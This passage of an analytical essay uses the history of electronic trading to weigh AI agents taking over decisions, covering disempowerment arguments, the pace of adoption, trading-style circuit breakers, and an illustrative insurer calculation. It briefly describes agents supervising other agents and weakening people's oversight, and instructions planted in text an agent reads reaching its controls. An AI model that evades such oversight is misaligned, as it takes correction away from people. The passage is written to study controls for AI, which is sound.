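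| Spreading | Often needed a new exchange or a change of rules | Can arrive in a software update | Less time to object |
| Speed | Milliseconds | Often minutes | More time to step in |
| Deadlines | Prices move while people think | Much of the work can wait | Manual work is more practical |
| Supervisor | People and simple automatic limits | Possibly another agent | People may lose two roles at once |

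The score also affects how quickly systems are adopted. Traders could compare the cost of dealing in London and Frankfurt to within a few cents per contract, so a small advantage was enough to make them switch. A hospital or a court can't compare an agent's decisions with a person's so easily. That makes a bad agent harder to detect, but it also makes it harder for a supplier to prove that a good agent should have the job.

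Trading has decades of regulation behind it, while most of what general agents do has no equivalent of the market access rule. But a comparison described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) found the EU's AI Act more detailed on risk management and human oversight than the EU's main provision on algorithmic trading. The Act's requirements apply to uses that the law treats as high-risk, so whether they cover an agent depends largely on what it does.

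An agent that supervises other agents would depart further from the trading record. In trading, people stopped quoting prices but kept the power to set limits and shut programs down. If an agent watches the alerts, judges which ones matter and decides whether to stop the work, the remaining people may lack the practice and information to disagree with it. Some of the monitoring failures suggest why firms will want such an agent anyway. At Citigroup, nobody on the covering desk worked out what 284 alerts in six seconds meant, but a capable agent might have.

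### Lost influence, slow adjustment, or both

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole societies more than with any one job. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems need human work. A government that depends on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. If AI systems do the work, that reason weakens, and money and political influence can then be used to weaken the effect of people's votes and buying choices. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. They think people's loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

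Trading shows that people can lose a decision role without losing influence. Floor brokers disappeared, but people still own the funds, decide what most of them hold and write the rules. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people would be expected to keep this influence while machines can do only the broker's part. The London ring supports their view that people have influence when institutions need them. Metal users got their dealers back because the exchange needed their business, while Chicago's livestock traders, who had nowhere else to trade, did not get theirs back.

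Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the disempowerment scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also resist, organise and fight over new technology, sometimes before it arrives, so events could branch or reverse. The ring and the rules that followed the flash crash are small examples. In both cases, though, the people who objected were still needed. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest for the early years of a transition, when almost everyone is still needed.

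Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also take AI to be transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who defend existing professions and procedures as if these should never change. For instance, they want to ask how to speed up clinical trials, if these slow the use of AI in medicine, without making them less safe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that change would be gradual, comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

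Exchanges waited decades to adopt electronic trading after the technology was available, which strongly supports Kapoor and colleagues' account of what sets the pace of adoption. But the trading record doesn't support the idea that adoption will stay slow because it started slowly. LIFFE's members resisted electronic trading for years, and then trading in Bund futures left the exchange within months.

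Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If that gap lasts, delegation should happen fastest where work is easiest to score, which is also where trading programs succeeded.

Their view and Kulveit and colleagues' differ less than they seem, because one is mainly about pace and the other about where the process ends, and a slow change can still be permanent. They do disagree about whether the obstacles will last. Many of these obstacles are people, such as a compliance officer who has to sign something or a manager who has to reorganise a department. The obstacles will shrink as AI improves if agents can take over those jobs too, but organisations will go on changing at human speed if law or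 custom keeps people in the jobs.

### Borrowing the controls from trading

Some writers look to markets for ways to govern AI agents. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats trading firms as a case study in layered oversight, from automatic limits that act within milliseconds to daily risk reviews and quarterly policy changes. It also finds that the rules changed faster after major disruptions, which is less encouraging because those changes came too late to prevent them.

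*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for economies in which AI agents deal with one another. The mildest would slow down particular agents or charge them more for each transaction, and the most drastic would pause all non-essential activity until someone worked out what was wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, to give others time to respond. It says the main obstacle is that no single organisation can intervene across a system made up of many organisations' agents. The large cloud companies might come closest to an exchange's power to halt everyone, but if they cut off a faulty group of agents, they could also stop a lot of unrelated work.

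*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested such controls in a simulated market with 400 agents. Adding hard limits and a fast set of rules that could act without waiting for the language model removed the crashes that the agents had caused or amplified. This held for all three language models the agents used. The paper recommends that an agent which breaches a limit should stop trading and keep its shares. Selling them would lower the price, causing other agents to breach their own limits and sell, which would lower it further.

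These results come from a simulated market in which every agent obeys the halt. Agents built on language models also have a weakness that older programs didn't, because someone can plant instructions in the text they read, and those instructions may also reach the controls.

Meelod, who draws heavily on Knight Capital, accepts that the comparison has limits. Agents do more kinds of work than trading programs, their mistakes are harder to interpret, and they may behave differently after a supplier's update. The harm may also be slow and hard to price, as with a biased hiring system, so there is no price band to trigger a halt. Meelod proposes borrowing questions from finance, such as who owns a limit and what happens to actions already under way. The proposal is modest, but for work like hiring it is more useful than a literal circuit breaker, because stopping the agent does nothing for applicants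 it has already turned down.

### A conditional estimate for another field

We can't use the trading record to predict how long serious competition will take to begin in another field, because even in trading it took anywhere from five to 29 years, depending on the market and the starting date. The later stages are more useful. If an organisation has begun to delegate, and decisions move to machines at a speed seen in trading, we can work out how long it has to change its mind.

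Take an insurer with 100 experienced people who settle routine household claims, and an agent that pays or refuses claims without anyone approving each one. Assume that:

- the agent already decides 10% of claims;
- the log-odds of its share rise by the same amount every month;
- managers ask whether the change was wise only when the agent decides half of all claims;
- the insurer cuts experienced staff in step with the work, so that 35 are left when the agent decides 65%;
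- it needs at least 35 to take the work back and train others.

The time for each stage is the change in log-odds divided by the monthly speed. At the speed of the NYSE's switch to automatic execution, 0.18 a month, going from 10% to 50% takes 2.20/0.18 = 12 months, and going from 50% to 65% takes 0.62/0.18 = 3.4 months.

| Speed taken from | Log-odds per month | From 10% to half | Time left to reverse |
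|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago futures, 2004–2015 | 0.035 | 63 months | 18 months |
| NYSE, 2006–07 | 0.18 | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| LIFFE's Bund pit, April 1998 | 0.60 | 3.7 months | 1 month |

Only the speeds are measured, and applying them to insurance is a guess. The 10%, the point at which managers take notice, the 35 people and the staffing policy are invented for the example.

The staffing policy matters more than the speed. Suppose the insurer stops hiring when the agent handles 10% of claims but dismisses nobody, and 10% of the staff leave each year. The staff would then take ten years to shrink to 35 people. At the NYSE's speed, managers would have about nine years left after noticing, instead of 3.4 months. The insurer would have to pay people who had less and less to do, and they would get out of practice unless it gave them real claims to settle.

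The table does not support a single forecast of how long the agent would take to go from 10% to half of all claims. Averaging the three speeds gives about eight months, while averaging the three durations gives 26 months, and nothing in the data favours either method.

More cases of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the markets adopted similar technology in the same few decades and affected one another. LIFFE's loss of the Bund, for example, helped persuade its members to automate the rest of the exchange. The seven markets timed earlier therefore provide far less information than seven independent trials would. People also study famous collapses more than uneventful survivals. The table has no speed for Eurex's failed attempt to take US Treasury futures from Chicago, although an insurer's agent might fail in the same way.

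The calculation can show how often someone would have to check how much has been delegated. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The recent British surveys of AI in finance have come out about two years apart. At LIFFE's fastest rate, a type of decision could go from 10% to 90% delegated in just over seven months, so the whole change could happen between two surveys.
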